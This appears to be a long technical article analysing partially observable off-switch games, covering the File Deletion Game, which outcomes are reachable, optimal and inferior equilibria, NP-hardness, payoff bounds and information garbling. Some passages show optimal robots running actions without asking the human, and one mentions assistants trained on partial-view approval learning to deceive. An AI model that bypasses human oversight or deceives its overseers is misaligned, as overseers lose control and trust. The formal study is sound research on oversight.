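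This explains why waiting with legacy code is even worse than giving up in the calculation above. The human would take the code to be modern, so she would make the wrong decision on either version. On version 2.0 she would approve it and lose a point, and on version 1.0 she would block it and miss a gain of 3.

In the File Deletion Game, though, the information doesn't change what she does. Being asked lowers her estimate from −1 to −5 on version 1.0, where she would have chosen OFF anyway, and raises it from 2 to 5 on version 2.0, where she would have chosen ON anyway. The assistant's gain over always asking comes entirely from running the legacy code on version 1.0.

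Suppose modern code on version 1.0 loses 2 points instead of 5. The optimal policy pair and its payoff of 7/4 stay the same, but the human would now choose ON for both versions if she used only her own information, since running unknown code on version 1.0 is worth (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 on average. She should choose OFF for version 1.0 only because the assistant has asked. If she ignored the fact that it asked, she would approve everything, and the two players could earn at most 5/4.

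To learn from the assistant's decision to ask, the human has to know under what circumstances it asks. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a broader class of games, a human who knows the rules and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs about the state. If she is unsure of the policy, a calibrated prior over the possible policies is enough.

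For example, suppose that in the modified game she gives probability q to an assistant that asks about all code, and 1 − q to one that asks only about modern code. By Bayes' rule, once it asks, the code is modern with probability 1/(1 + q). On version 1.0, choosing ON is then worth

(3q − 2)/(1 + q)

This is negative when q is below two thirds, so she needs only moderate confidence in the assistant's policy to respond correctly. Above two thirds, she treats the question as routine and lets modern code through. Tong reaches a similar conclusion in the warehouse game, where a request for oversight works as a warning only if the operator treats it as credible.

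### Which outcomes the players can reach

If both players could see the whole table, they would run the code only in the two cells with positive payoffs, which would yield (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The optimal policy pair yields 1/4 less because no pair of policies runs the code in exactly those two cells.

Garber and colleagues explain their results by saying that an optimal pair takes the action in the best set of states that the players can pick out with their information. They don't state a general test for which sets the players can pick out, but one follows from their definition in a few lines. If the states are arranged in a table with human observations as rows and robot observations as columns, deterministic policies can produce a given set of states in which the pair acts exactly when each column of the set contains every row, no rows, or the same fixed set of rows.

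To see that every acted set has this form, fix any pair of policies and let R be the set of observations for which the human chooses ON. If the robot acts on an observation, the action goes ahead whatever the human has seen, so the column for that observation is full. If the robot shuts down, the column is empty. If it waits, the action goes ahead only in the rows in R. R is the same for every column where the robot waits, because the human's policy depends only on her own observation and the robot's waiting looks the same to her in each of them.

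Conversely, for any set of cells that passes the test, there is a pair of policies that produces exactly that set. The human chooses ON in the common set of rows, and the robot acts in the full columns, shuts down in the empty ones and waits in the rest. Cells with zero probability can count as either in or out of the set, since they never occur.

In the File Deletion Game, the ideal set contains only version 1.0 in the legacy column and only version 2.0 in the modern column. The set fails the test because the columns differ and neither is full or empty. The assistant would have to ask about both types of code, and a human with version 1.0 would have to say yes to one and no to the other without knowing which type the assistant was asking about.

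The test also gives a shorter proof that 7/4 is the maximum. Any acted set that the players can reach must differ from the ideal one in at least one cell. Each difference lowers the expected payoff by a quarter of that cell's absolute value, because the players either miss a gain or accept a loss. The smallest absolute value in the table is the 1 point lost when legacy code runs on version 2.0. Adding that cell fills the legacy column, and the resulting set passes the test. Every other change lowers the expected payoff by more, so this is the only optimal acted set.

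An equivalent test uses the rows. When the human plays OFF, a row of the acted set contains only the columns in which the robot acts by itself, and when the human plays ON, it also contains the columns in which the robot waits. The rows can therefore take at most two forms, and one must contain the other. In the ideal set, the row for version 1.0 contains only legacy code and the row for version 2.0 contains only modern code. Neither row contains the other, so the set fails the test.

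A two-by-two table has 16 possible acted sets, and 14 of them pass. The two that fail are the ideal set and its opposite, which runs the code only where it does harm. In larger tables, much less is within reach. With m human observations and n robot observations, the number of sets that pass is

2ⁿ + (2ᵐ − 2)(3ⁿ − 2ⁿ)

The first term counts the sets in which every column is full or empty, and the second counts all the other sets.

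| Observations per player | Possible acted sets | Sets the players can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 512 | 122 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 926 |

These counts show how little two players can coordinate when one can only ask or not ask and the other can only say yes or no. They don't measure how much payoff the players lose, since the best achievable set may be nearly as good as the ideal one.

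This problem does not arise in the 2016 game because its robot observes nothing, so the table has only one column. Any set of rows passes the test, including the ideal set, which the robot can produce by waiting. Tong's later game is structured similarly to the PO-OSG. Its robot can only proceed or ask, asking may lower the payoff, and the best one-round plan is again found by maximizing over pairs of sets, one set for each player.

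### The wider family of assistance games

The PO-OSG is a one-step case of a *partially observable assistance game*, the class that Emmons and colleagues study. Such a game can last many steps. At each step the human and the assistant each choose an action, the world changes in response, and each gets a new private observation. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, they share a reward that depends partly on something only the human knows. Computer scientists call the general form a *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, in which several agents work towards one goal, each using its own information, and the world's next state depends only on its present state and their actions.

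Turning a PO-OSG into one of these games takes little work. The human's preferences, which the PO-OSG treats as part of the state and of what she observes, become a separate item. The robot can act, wait or shut down, and the game ends after one step. The order of moves needs no special treatment. The human seems to move second, but her choice counts only if the robot waits, so she can choose ON or OFF in advance. She should assume that the robot will wait, because otherwise her choice makes no difference.

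Placing the off-switch game in this class connects it with other effects of partial observation. Emmons and colleagues found that an assistant that fully shares the human's goals must sometimes take an action that hides information from her, even when another action would have the same effect on the world and hide nothing. In those cases, she can infer something more important that only the assistant knows from its choice of action, much as she can infer from the file assistant's decision to ask that its code is modern. A Berkeley dissertation, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, analyzes the off-switch results and this hiding of information in one framework. It also covers a third problem, in which training an assistant on the approval of people who see only part of what it does can lead it to deceive them.

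## Optimal policy pairs: existence, uniqueness and the difficulty of finding them

The File Deletion Game has exactly one optimal policy pair, which can be found with a four-row table. Other partially observable off-switch games have several, so the human and the robot may choose policies from different pairs. A search can also end at a pair that neither player can improve by changing only their own policy, even though a better pair exists. In large games, no known method is guaranteed to find an optimal pair in a reasonable time.

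### Every finite game has an optimal pair

A deterministic policy for the human assigns ON or OFF to each of her possible observations, so if she has m possible observations, she has 2ᵐ such policies. The robot has three moves, so with n possible observations it has 3ⁿ. In the File Deletion Game that makes 4 × 9 = 36 pairs. Because the number of pairs is finite, at least one has the highest payoff of all deterministic pairs.

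Randomising can't improve on the best deterministic policy pair. If the human's policy is fixed and the robot randomises between two moves on some observation, its expected payoff is a weighted average of the two moves' expected payoffs. This average can't exceed the larger of the two, so the robot does at least as well by always making the better move. Making this change for every observation gives the robot a deterministic policy. The human's policy can then be made deterministic in the same way, with the robot's new policy held fixed. Neither step lowers the payoff, so for any randomised pair there is a deterministic pair at least as good. Garber and colleagues use this argument to show that they can restrict their analysis to deterministic pairs.

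For example, suppose the human tosses a coin whenever the file assistant asks her anything. The assistant always asks about modern code, and tosses a coin between running legacy code and asking about it. Their payoff is 3/8. Running legacy code is worth 1 and asking about it is worth 1/2, so the assistant should always run it, which raises the payoff to 1/2. With modern code all three moves are worth 0, so it can keep asking. Since the human now knows that every question concerns modern code, she should choose OFF on version 1.0 and ON on version 2.0, which raises the payoff to 7/4.

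The counting argument works only if the sets of observations are finite. If a sensor reading can be any real number, the robot has infinitely many policies, and an infinite set of payoffs need not have a largest member, just as there is no largest number below 1. *A topology for Team Policies and Existence of Optimal Team Policies* (2017) proves that, under mild technical conditions, an optimum still exists for teams, which are groups of decision-makers with a common goal and different information.

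### When there is only one

The averaging argument also shows that an optimal randomised pair is always a mixture of optimal deterministic pairs. The payoff of a randomised pair is a weighted average of the payoffs of the deterministic pairs that the coin tosses can produce. If that average equals the highest possible payoff, each of those deterministic pairs must reach that payoff too. Garber and colleagues give only a sketch of a proof for this result, which the averaging argument completes.

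If only one deterministic pair is optimal, no randomised pair is optimal, because an optimal randomised pair would have to mix at least two optimal deterministic pairs. Checking the 36 deterministic pairs is therefore enough to show that the file assistant's optimal plan is unique.

An optimal pair can be unique only if the human's decision affects the outcome. If the robot never waits, her choice has no effect, so all her policies do equally well. If the robot waits on some observation and she would then choose ON whatever she had seen, it could act on that observation instead, with the same result. Likewise, if she would always choose OFF, it could shut down. So in a unique optimum the robot waits on at least one observation, and whenever it waits there is some chance that she will allow the action and some chance that she will block it. The file assistant's plan meets this condition, since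 the human blocks modern code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0.

Even so, the best robot sometimes leaves nothing to the human. If legacy code were always worth running and modern code never were, the assistant could run all legacy code and discard all modern code without asking. It could also ask about legacy code and have the human approve it every time. Both plans have the same acted set and the same payoff, and differ only in how much the assistant defers. A statement about how often an optimal robot defers is therefore well defined only if the robot defers equally often in every optimal pair.

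### Two optimal pairs and no way to choose

Ties can do more harm than that. In another example, which Garber and colleagues use to study the effect of noise, the human and the robot each privately see a digit, 1 or 2, and the four combinations are equally likely. The action is worth +2 if the digits differ and −1 if they match.

| | Robot sees 1 | Robot sees 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human sees 1 | −1 | +2 |
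| Human sees 2 | +2 | −1 |

Ideally, the action would go ahead only in the two cells worth +2. As in the File Deletion Game, no pair of policies achieves this, and the best alternative is to accept one of the two losses. If the robot acts on 1 and waits on 2, and the human chooses ON only when she sees 1, they earn (−1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 3/4. They earn the same if the robot acts on 2 and waits on 1, and the human chooses ON only when she sees 2. These two pairs are the only deterministic optima.

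The rules don't favour either option, so the players need a convention. The next table shows what happens if they haven't agreed on one.

| | Human chooses ON only for 1 | Human chooses ON only for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts on 1, waits on 2 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Robot acts on 2, waits on 1 | 0 | 3/4 |

If the human and the robot each pick a convention at random, they earn 3/8 on average, whereas a robot that ignores the human and always acts earns 1/2. So a robot that doesn't know which convention she follows should always act without waiting for her, even though she is rational. Waiting on one of the digits is better only if the robot is more than two thirds sure of her convention.

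A small change in the payoffs would break the tie. If the action lost only 0.9 when both players saw 1, the first pair would be worth 0.775 and the second would still be worth 0.75. Each player could then work out which pair to use, but only if both knew the payoffs accurately enough to notice the difference.

Machine learning researchers have encountered the same problem with agents trained to cooperate. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that many cooperative tasks have several optimal strategies, and nothing guarantees that two agents trained separately will settle on compatible conventions. An agent that practises only with copies of itself can develop conventions that nobody else shares. To find strategies that work with unfamiliar partners, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used known symmetries of the task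 to pair the agent with mirror-image versions of itself. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents trained this way scored higher with independently trained partners, and in preliminary tests they did better with people than the best agents trained by self-play.

In the digit game, swapping 1 and 2 is such a symmetry. A robot trained with mirror-image partners would meet each convention half the time, so it would have no reason to wait for any partner and would give up the chance of 3/4 for a safe 1/2. That is sensible with a stranger but wasteful with a person who could agree on a convention beforehand.

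### Pairs that neither player can improve alone

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. Every optimal pair is an equilibrium, because if one player could raise the common payoff alone, the pair would not be optimal. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, give an example of an equilibrium that is not optimal, with two driverless taxis and two groups of passengers. The taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If each tosses a coin to choose a group, they earn 1.5 on average. Neither can improve on this alone, because whichever group it chooses, the other taxi will choose the same one half the time. They could earn 2 by agreeing which group each will serve.

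The File Deletion Game has inferior equilibria too. In one, the assistant asks about legacy code and discards modern code, and the human chooses ON only on version 1.0. The action then goes ahead only when the code is legacy and the version is 1.0, so the pair earns 3/4, less than half of the optimal 7/4.

The human can't do better by changing only her own policy. If the assistant asks, she knows the code is legacy code. Running it is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, so she is right to choose ON for 1.0 and OFF for 2.0.

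The assistant can't do better by changing only its own policy either. With legacy code, asking is worth (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, acting is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and shutting down is worth 0. With modern code, asking is worth (−5 + 0)/2 = −2.5, because this human approves modern code only on the version it crashes. Acting and shutting down are both worth 0, so shutting down is a best response.

To reach the optimum, both players would have to change at once.

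| | Human chooses ON only on version 1.0 | Human chooses ON only on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks about legacy code, discards modern code | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| Assistant runs legacy code, asks about modern code | −3/4 | 7/4 |

The human interprets a question as being about legacy code because the assistant asks only about legacy code, and the assistant asks only about legacy code because she interprets questions that way. As in the digit game, the meaning of a question is a convention. Here one convention is better than the other, but if the players have settled on the worse one, neither gains by switching alone.

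Seven of the 36 deterministic policy pairs are equilibria. One is the optimum, two are worth 3/4, and the other four, in which the assistant never asks, are worth 1/2. The human would approve anything in two of those four and nothing in the other two.

Game theorists often dismiss an equilibrium if it rests on an unreasonable response to a move that nobody makes. In a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which Garber and colleagues suggest as a topic for future work, each choice must be the best one given some belief, even after an unexpected move. This rules out the equilibrium in which the human would approve nothing. To refuse on version 1.0, she must give legacy code a probability of at most 5/8, and to refuse on version 2.0, at least 5/6. She learns nothing about the code from her version number, so she must hold the same belief in both cases, and no belief meets both conditions. The equilibrium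 in which she would approve anything survives, because it only requires her to give legacy code a probability between 5/8 and 5/6, but it is worth just 1/2.

Inferior equilibria matter because many search methods improve one policy at a time. Suppose the assistant and the human take turns switching to a best response. They reach 7/4 at once if she starts by approving only on version 2.0, but stay at 3/4 if she starts by approving only on version 1.0. If she starts by approving everything or nothing, the result depends on how the assistant breaks ties.

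Garber and colleagues accept that their conclusions about optimal pairs may not describe learning algorithms that fail to find them. In the equilibrium worth 3/4, the assistant never bypasses the human, whereas in the optimum it runs legacy code without permission. The assistant defers in the weaker equilibrium partly because of a bad convention, though an observer who saw only its behaviour might prefer it. Even an assistant that is never allowed to act alone can achieve 5/4, which is more than this equilibrium gives.

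It is easy to check whether either player can improve a policy pair by changing only their own policy. Tsitsiklis and Athans, in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (1985), point out that there is no simple test of whether a pair that neither player can improve alone is also the best for the team. They regard this as the real source of difficulty in such problems.

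### Computing the best pair

One sure method is to try every human policy, as in the File Deletion Game. Let d(h, r) be what the cell for human observation h and robot observation r adds to the expected payoff if the action goes ahead there. It is the probability of the cell times the average gain from acting in it. In the File Deletion Game, each d is a quarter of the number in the payoff table. Let T be the set of observations for which the human chooses ON. If u_o is zero, the best possible payoff is

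V = max over T of Σᵣ max{ 0, Σₕ d(h, r), Σ_{h in T} d(h, r) }

For each robot observation, the three terms in the braces are the values of shutting down, acting and waiting. Once T is fixed, the robot can pick the largest term separately for each observation, because its choice for legacy code doesn't affect the value it gets from modern code. If T contains only version 2.0, the formula gives 1/2 + 5/4 = 7/4, as before.

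One can also search from the robot's side. Let W be the set of observations on which it waits. Then

V = max over W of [ Σ_{r not in W} max{ 0, Σₕ d(h, r) } + Σₕ max{ 0, Σ_{r in W} d(h, r) } ]

The first sum covers the observations on which the robot decides alone, and the second covers those it leaves to the human. In the 2016 game the robot has only one observation, so there are two choices of W to compare. If W is empty, the formula gives max(E[U], 0), and if W contains the observation, it gives E[max(U, 0)]. These are the two sides of the original inequality.

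The two formulas need 2ᵐ and 2ⁿ trials, and one can use whichever is smaller, so the problem doesn't become intractable just because the robot has vastly more information than the human. If the human has 10 possible observations and the robot has a million, there are 1,024 human policies to try, each taking about 10 million additions, which a computer can manage. But with 300 observations on each side, the number of trials has 91 digits. The number of possible observations also grows quickly with the number of facts observed. A person who checks ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 possible observations, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ policies.

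### Why no shortcut is likely

Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given game has a policy pair with an expected payoff of at least a given number k is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which one can check a proposed "yes" in a time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. An NP-complete question is as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

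The question is in NP because one pass through the table is enough to add up a given policy pair's payoff. To show that it is as hard as any other question in NP, Garber and colleagues translate a known hard problem, MAX-CUT, into an off-switch game. The task in MAX-CUT is to split a set of points, some of which are linked by lines, into two groups so that at least k lines run between the groups.

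For a network of n points, the game works as follows. The human and the robot each privately see a point, and all n² combinations are equally likely. The action is worth

- −n⁴ if they see the same point
- n² if they see two points joined by a line
- 0 otherwise

Any split of the network into two groups gives a policy pair. The robot waits if its point is in the first group and otherwise shuts down. The human chooses ON if her point is in the second group. The action goes ahead only if the two points lie on opposite sides of the split, so it never goes ahead when both players have the same point. Each line across the split has a probability of 1/n² and a payoff of n², so it adds 1 to the expected payoff, which therefore equals the number of lines across the split.

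Conversely, a good policy pair gives a good split. Acting on even one pair of identical points lowers the average payoff by n⁴/n² = n², which is more than the n(n − 1) that all the lines together can add at most. A policy pair with a payoff of zero or more must therefore never act on identical points. So the robot never acts without asking, and its waiting points don't overlap with the human's ON points. The payoff then counts the lines between these two groups. Any leftover points can go into either group without removing a line from the count. A fast method for finding the best policy pair would thus solve MAX-CUT as well.

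In a triangle, for example, n is 3. Acting on the same point loses 81, and acting on two different points gains 9. If the robot waits only on the first point and the human chooses ON for the other two, they earn (9 + 9)/9 = 2. They can't do better, because no split of the triangle's corners into two groups separates all three pairs.

The robot never acts alone in these games, so the problem remains hard even when the robot may only ask or shut down. It also remains hard without the huge penalty for matching points. Tsitsiklis and Athans studied two sensors that each send one bit to a central processor, which accepts a hypothesis only if both bits are 1. Similarly, in an off-switch game where the robot can't act alone, the action goes ahead only if the robot asks and the human says ON. Choosing sensor rules that minimise the probability of error is the same task as maximising a payoff of +1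 for correct actions and −1 for wrong ones. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that this problem is also NP-complete.

*On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* (Chu and Halpern, 2018) gives a similar result for a wider class of games, in which two players with a common payoff each move once after a random draw. There it is hard even to find a pair guaranteed to earn a fixed fraction of the best payoff. Chu and Halpern add that researchers have had some success with NP-complete problems in practice. These theorems concern the worst case, and a particular game may be much easier.

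### Easier cases

It is easy to tell whether a perfect pair exists, meaning one that acts wherever acting helps and nowhere that it harms. In such a pair, the robot must wait on every observation for which acting sometimes helps and sometimes harms. By the earlier test for acted sets, a perfect pair exists exactly when none of the human's rows contains both a gain and a loss on those observations. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, studied such a question for two agents who must make compatible decisions without communicating. They found that it is easy if each agent has two options but NP-complete if one of them has three or more. The robot has three options, but the check stays simple because two of them leave the human no decision to make. The hard part is finding the best pair when no perfect one exists.

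Some compromises are easy to find as well. Suppose that felling the garden tree is worth either +10 or −10, and that the owner and the robot have separate evidence about which. Their evidence is *conditionally independent* if, once the true value is fixed, what one of them sees gives no information about what the other sees. When the robot asks, the owner uses Bayes' rule to multiply her odds by a factor that, under this condition, is the same whatever she has seen. She can therefore rank her observations by how strongly they favour felling and choose ON above some cut-off. With 300 possible observations, she has 301 cut-offs to try instead of 2³⁰⁰ policies, and the robot's best response to each is quick to compute. Tsitsiklis and Athans describe the same shortcut for their sensors. The shortcut doesn't help in the File Deletion Game, where the payoff depends on whether the two observations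 fit together.

The problem also becomes easy if the human ignores the fact that the robot asked, because we can then work out her policy first and the robot's best response to it afterwards.

### One round and many

The off-switch game is easier than the general problem of controlling a team over many steps. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that the general problem is complete for *nondeterministic exponential time* (NEXP), even with two agents. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which checking an answer may take exponential time.

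In a game with many steps, a policy has to give a move for every history of observations. If an agent can see one of two things at each step, there are over a million possible histories after 20 steps, and writing the policy down takes time exponential in the number of steps. In a one-round off-switch game, a policy only has to list one move for each possible observation.

| Problem | Difficulty |
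|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state, many steps | polynomial time |
| One agent with partial information, many steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Human and robot in a one-round off-switch game | NP-complete |
| Two agents with private information, many steps | NEXP-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. NEXP-complete problems are proven to have no fast solutions, which nobody has proved for NP-complete problems. The proof covers the general class, so it doesn't settle how hard a repeated off-switch game would be. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies special cases that range in difficulty from NEXP down to polynomial time.

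*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the step from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief. A single agent with partial information can plan from one set of probabilities that sums up everything it has seen, but two agents with private observations have no such set in common. If a communication channel makes every observation public, the problem becomes one of central control again, and the one-round game also becomes simpler because a single pass through the table finds every cell worth acting in.

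## Payoff guarantees, and when one side can decide alone

Finding the best policy pair in a large game may take too long, but one pass through the payoff table gives bounds on that pair's payoff. The same calculation shows when the players lose nothing by letting one of them make every decision.

### Two lower limits and an upper one

Set the payoff of inaction to zero, and let d(h, r) again be what the cell for human observation h and robot observation r adds to the expected payoff if the action goes ahead there. If the robot always waits, the human learns nothing from its waiting and has only her own observation to go on. She does best to add up each row of the table and approve the action where the total is positive, which earns

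H = Σₕ max{ 0, Σᵣ d(h, r) }

If the robot never waits, it does best to add up each column in the same way, which earns

R = Σᵣ max{ 0, Σₕ d(h, r) }

The players can always choose either plan, so the optimal payoff V is at least the larger of H and R.

For an upper limit, imagine a single decision-maker who sees both observations and can treat every cell separately. This person acts wherever d is positive and earns

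C = Σ max{ 0, d(h, r) }

where the sum runs over all the cells. The human and the robot can't beat this. Under any pair of policies, whether the action goes ahead depends only on h, r and perhaps some coin tosses, so someone who saw both observations could copy what the pair does. Putting the limits together gives

max(H, R) ≤ V ≤ C

In the File Deletion Game, H is 1, R is 1/2 and C is 2, so the optimum of 7/4 lies near the top of the range. An assistant that ran all code regardless of type would also earn 1/2, so knowing the type is worth nothing by itself. Combined with the human's knowledge of the version, it raises the payoff by 3/4, from the 1 point she could earn without it to 7/4.

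The lower limits give a quick test for a bad convention. The six inferior deterministic equilibria of the File Deletion Game all yield less than H, so either player can see that they should agree on a different convention.

The upper limit helps a designer who is considering making the robot always ask. This rule reduces the payoff by V − H, which is at most C − H, the amount the human would gain if she could also see the robot's observation. In the File Deletion Game, C − H is 1 point and the actual loss is 3/4. If the robot knows little that would change the human's mind, always asking loses little, even in a game too large to solve.

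The optimum can also be far below C. Suppose the human and the robot each see a digit from 0 to 9, with all 100 combinations equally likely, and the action gains 100 if the digits match and loses 100 if they don't. Someone who saw both digits would earn 10 on average, so C is 10. The human and the robot can do no better than to agree on one digit, such as 7. The robot waits if it sees 7 and otherwise shuts down, the human approves only if she also sees 7, and they earn 1 on average. Adding a second digit to the plan would gain one more match but also let through two mismatches. With n digits, the same plan earns 1/n of C, so the players aren't guaranteed any fixed fraction of C.

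| Game | Robot never waits (R) | Robot always waits (H) | Optimum (V) | One decision-maker sees both observations (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden, as in the 2016 game | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| File Deletion | 1/2 | 1 | 7/4 | 2 |
| Two digits, action pays if they differ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Ten digits, action pays if they match | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

### When one player's observations are redundant

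In the first row of the table, H equals C, so always waiting must be optimal. Garber and colleagues prove that when the robot's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the robot always waits. They also prove that when the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the robot never waits.

Both results follow from the limits above. If the robot's observation adds nothing to the human's, the average gain from acting is the same in every cell of a given row of the table. The values of d in that row differ only because some cells are more likely than others, so they all have the same sign. Adding up the row and dropping a negative total therefore gives the same result as dropping the negative entries and then adding. So H equals C, and since V lies between them, always waiting is optimal. If the human's observations are redundant,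 the same argument applied to the columns shows that R equals C.

The 2016 theorem is a special case. In that game, H and C are both E[max(U, 0)] and R is max(E[U], 0), so the original inequality is R ≤ C.

The general result doesn't require either player to know the state. Suppose felling the garden tree is again worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, but now the owner doesn't know which. She has a tree surgeon's report that is right 80 per cent of the time. The robot has scanned a smudged copy of the report and misreads the verdict one time in twelve, so its reading is right 75 per cent of the time. The owner doesn't know what the robot read, but she doesn't need to, because she has the original. If the robot always waits for her decision, they earn 4 on average, which is the most anyone could earn using both readings. If it decides alone, they earn 3.5.

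In the next case, the robot has its own sensor instead of the copy. The sensor is also right 75 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the surgeon's. The robot still earns 3.5 by itself, but its information is no longer redundant. The table shows what each combination of evidence adds to the expected payoff if the tree comes down.

| Owner's report | Robot's evidence | Robot has a smudged copy | Robot has its own sensor |
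|---|---|---|---|
| fell | fell | +3.67 | +3.4 |
| fell | keep | +0.33 | +0.6 |
| keep | fell | −0.17 | +0.1 |
| keep | keep | −1.83 | −2.1 |

The third line changes sign because a separate sensor provides real evidence, whereas a robot that reads "fell" on a smudged copy of a report against felling has simply misread it. When the sensor favours felling and the report is against it, the sensor's evidence and the initial odds together slightly outweigh the report. C rises to 4.1, which the players can reach only if the robot fells the tree without asking whenever its sensor favours felling, and otherwise asks and the owner follows the report.

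This robot bypasses the owner 55 per cent of the time, although its evidence is less reliable than hers. She would usually have agreed, but in 17 cases out of 100 she would have refused, and felling turns out to be right in nine of those and wrong in eight. Bypassing her gains only a tenth of a point over always asking. A designer who cares at all about keeping the owner in charge might well give that up.

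If the sensor were right only 70 per cent of the time, it would never outweigh the report, and always waiting would again earn the highest possible payoff. The sensor would still give the owner some information, so redundancy is sufficient for this result but not necessary. To reach C, always waiting requires that no row of the table contain both a gain and a loss. In this example, that holds as long as the sensor is right less than about 73 per cent of the time.

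Garber and colleagues claim only that *some* optimal pair has the robot always wait. If both players see exactly the same thing, each one's observations are redundant, so always waiting and never waiting are both optimal, and a designer can require waiting without lowering the payoff. When the robot's observations are redundant, the robot always waits in *every* optimal pair if, whatever it has seen, there is still some chance that the human has good reason to approve and some chance that she has good reason to refuse. This is because acting alone would sometimes override a justified refusal, and shutting down would sometimes miss a justified approval. In the 2016 game, this reduces to the earlier condition that U might be positive and might be negative.

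Garber and colleagues also have a version for particular observations. If an observation tells the robot exactly what the human has seen, the robot never needs to wait after making it, because it can work out her answer itself. If the robot knows that the human is aware of what it has observed, as with an alarm that also rings on her phone, it can always wait, because she will decide knowing both observations. After other observations, the robot may still do better to bypass her. A message that gives one player's whole observation to the other has the same effect as redundancy.

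### Adding noise to what the players see

Between these extremes, each player knows something useful that the other doesn't. To say what happens when one of them learns more, we need to define "more information".

For a single decision-maker, there are two natural definitions of when one source of information is more informative than another. Under the first, it must be at least as useful in every possible decision. Under the second, it must be possible to reproduce the other source by *garbling* this one, which means adding noise to it. The two definitions are equivalent. Sherman and Stein proved this for sources with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction. Statisticians call the resulting ranking Blackwell's order. Good's theorem on the value of free evidence covers the extreme case, in which the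 second source is pure noise.

With two players, noise can also affect what each knows about the other, so Garber and colleagues distinguish three kinds of garbling:

- In an *independent* garbling, each player's observation gets its own noise, whatever the other player has seen.
- In a *coordinated* garbling, a random draw that has nothing to do with the state first picks one of several independent garblings.
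- In an *arbitrary* garbling, the new observations can depend on both of the old ones in any way.

Garber and colleagues call one observation structure more informative than another if a coordinated garbling turns the first into the second. They take this definition from Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya's *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (2010), which compares information structures by the highest payoff that players with a common interest can reach. They also take from it the guarantee that a more informative structure never lowers the optimal payoff.

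This guarantee has a short proof. Suppose independent noise turns structure A into structure B. Players who have A can each generate that noise privately, add it to their own observations, and follow the best policies for B. Their expected payoff then equals that of the best pair under B, so the best pair under A earns at least as much. If the noise is coordinated, the players would also need a shared random draw. But their expected payoff is an average over the possible results of that draw, so they can agree beforehand to act on the most favourable result instead of drawing.

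As an example of independent noise, suppose the human in the File Deletion Game reads her version number from a label that is wrong one time in ten. The best plan stays the same, except that the human goes by the label. Legacy code still contributes 1/2 to the expected payoff. Modern code now contributes (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5)/4 = 1 instead of 5/4, so the total falls from 7/4 to 3/2. A human with an accurate label could get the same result by deliberately misreading it one time in ten, but she has no reason to.

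As an example of coordinated noise, suppose a coin toss decides which player's screen goes blank. On heads, the human can't see the version, so the assistant decides alone and the players earn 1/2. On tails, the assistant can't see the code type, so the human decides alone and they earn 1. Their average payoff is 3/4, which is still less than they would earn with two working screens. Independent noise couldn't produce this pattern, because exactly one screen is blank every time.

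Garber and colleagues use the guarantee to prove their redundancy result, by a longer route than the one above. They first give the robot an exact copy of the human's observation. The robot then knows nothing the human doesn't, so always waiting is optimal. Next they add noise to the robot's copy until the two observations are related as they were in the original game. The noise can't raise the optimal payoff. It also doesn't lower the payoff from always waiting, because a robot that always waits ignores what it sees. Always waiting is therefore optimal in the original game too.

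The guarantee covers the best payoff the two players can reach together. It doesn't cover how often the robot waits when they do, and it can fail if the human ignores that the robot asked.

### Noise that brings new information

The definition has to exclude arbitrary garblings because some of them help the players. Garber and colleagues show this with the game in which each player sees a digit, 1 or 2, and the action gains 2 if the digits differ and loses 1 if they match. Its optimal pairs earn 3/4. Suppose instead that the human learns only whether the digits differ and the robot learns nothing. Then the robot waits, the human approves when the digits differ, and they earn (2 + 2)/4 = 1.

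The replacement counts as a garbling because anyone who saw both digits could work out whether they differ, while someone who knew only that they match couldn't tell whether both are 1 or both are 2. The two players together have less information than before, yet they earn more, because the garbling in effect gives the human the useful part of the robot's digit. Two players who each add noise to their own digit without communicating could never do this, so the first step in the proof of the guarantee fails.

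Garber and colleagues describe the second structure as "better in optimal play", which they define as at least as good for every prior and every payoff. That claim fails if the two digits stay the same but the action gains 2 when both are 1, loses 2 when both are 2, and loses 1 when they differ. With the original observations, the robot waits only if it sees a 1, the human approves only after seeing a 1, and the pair earns 1/2. A human who knows only whether the digits differ can't tell the good case from the worst one, so the pair earns 0. Which structure is better therefore depends on the payoffs. The original example still works, because it needs only one game in which an arbitrary garbling helps.

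### Does a better structure have to be more informative?

Garber and colleagues state their theorem as an equivalence. In the second half, they claim that if one observation structure is at least as good as another in every off-switch game, then it is more informative. Both the full and conference versions of their paper present the whole theorem as a direct corollary of the result by Lehrer and colleagues.

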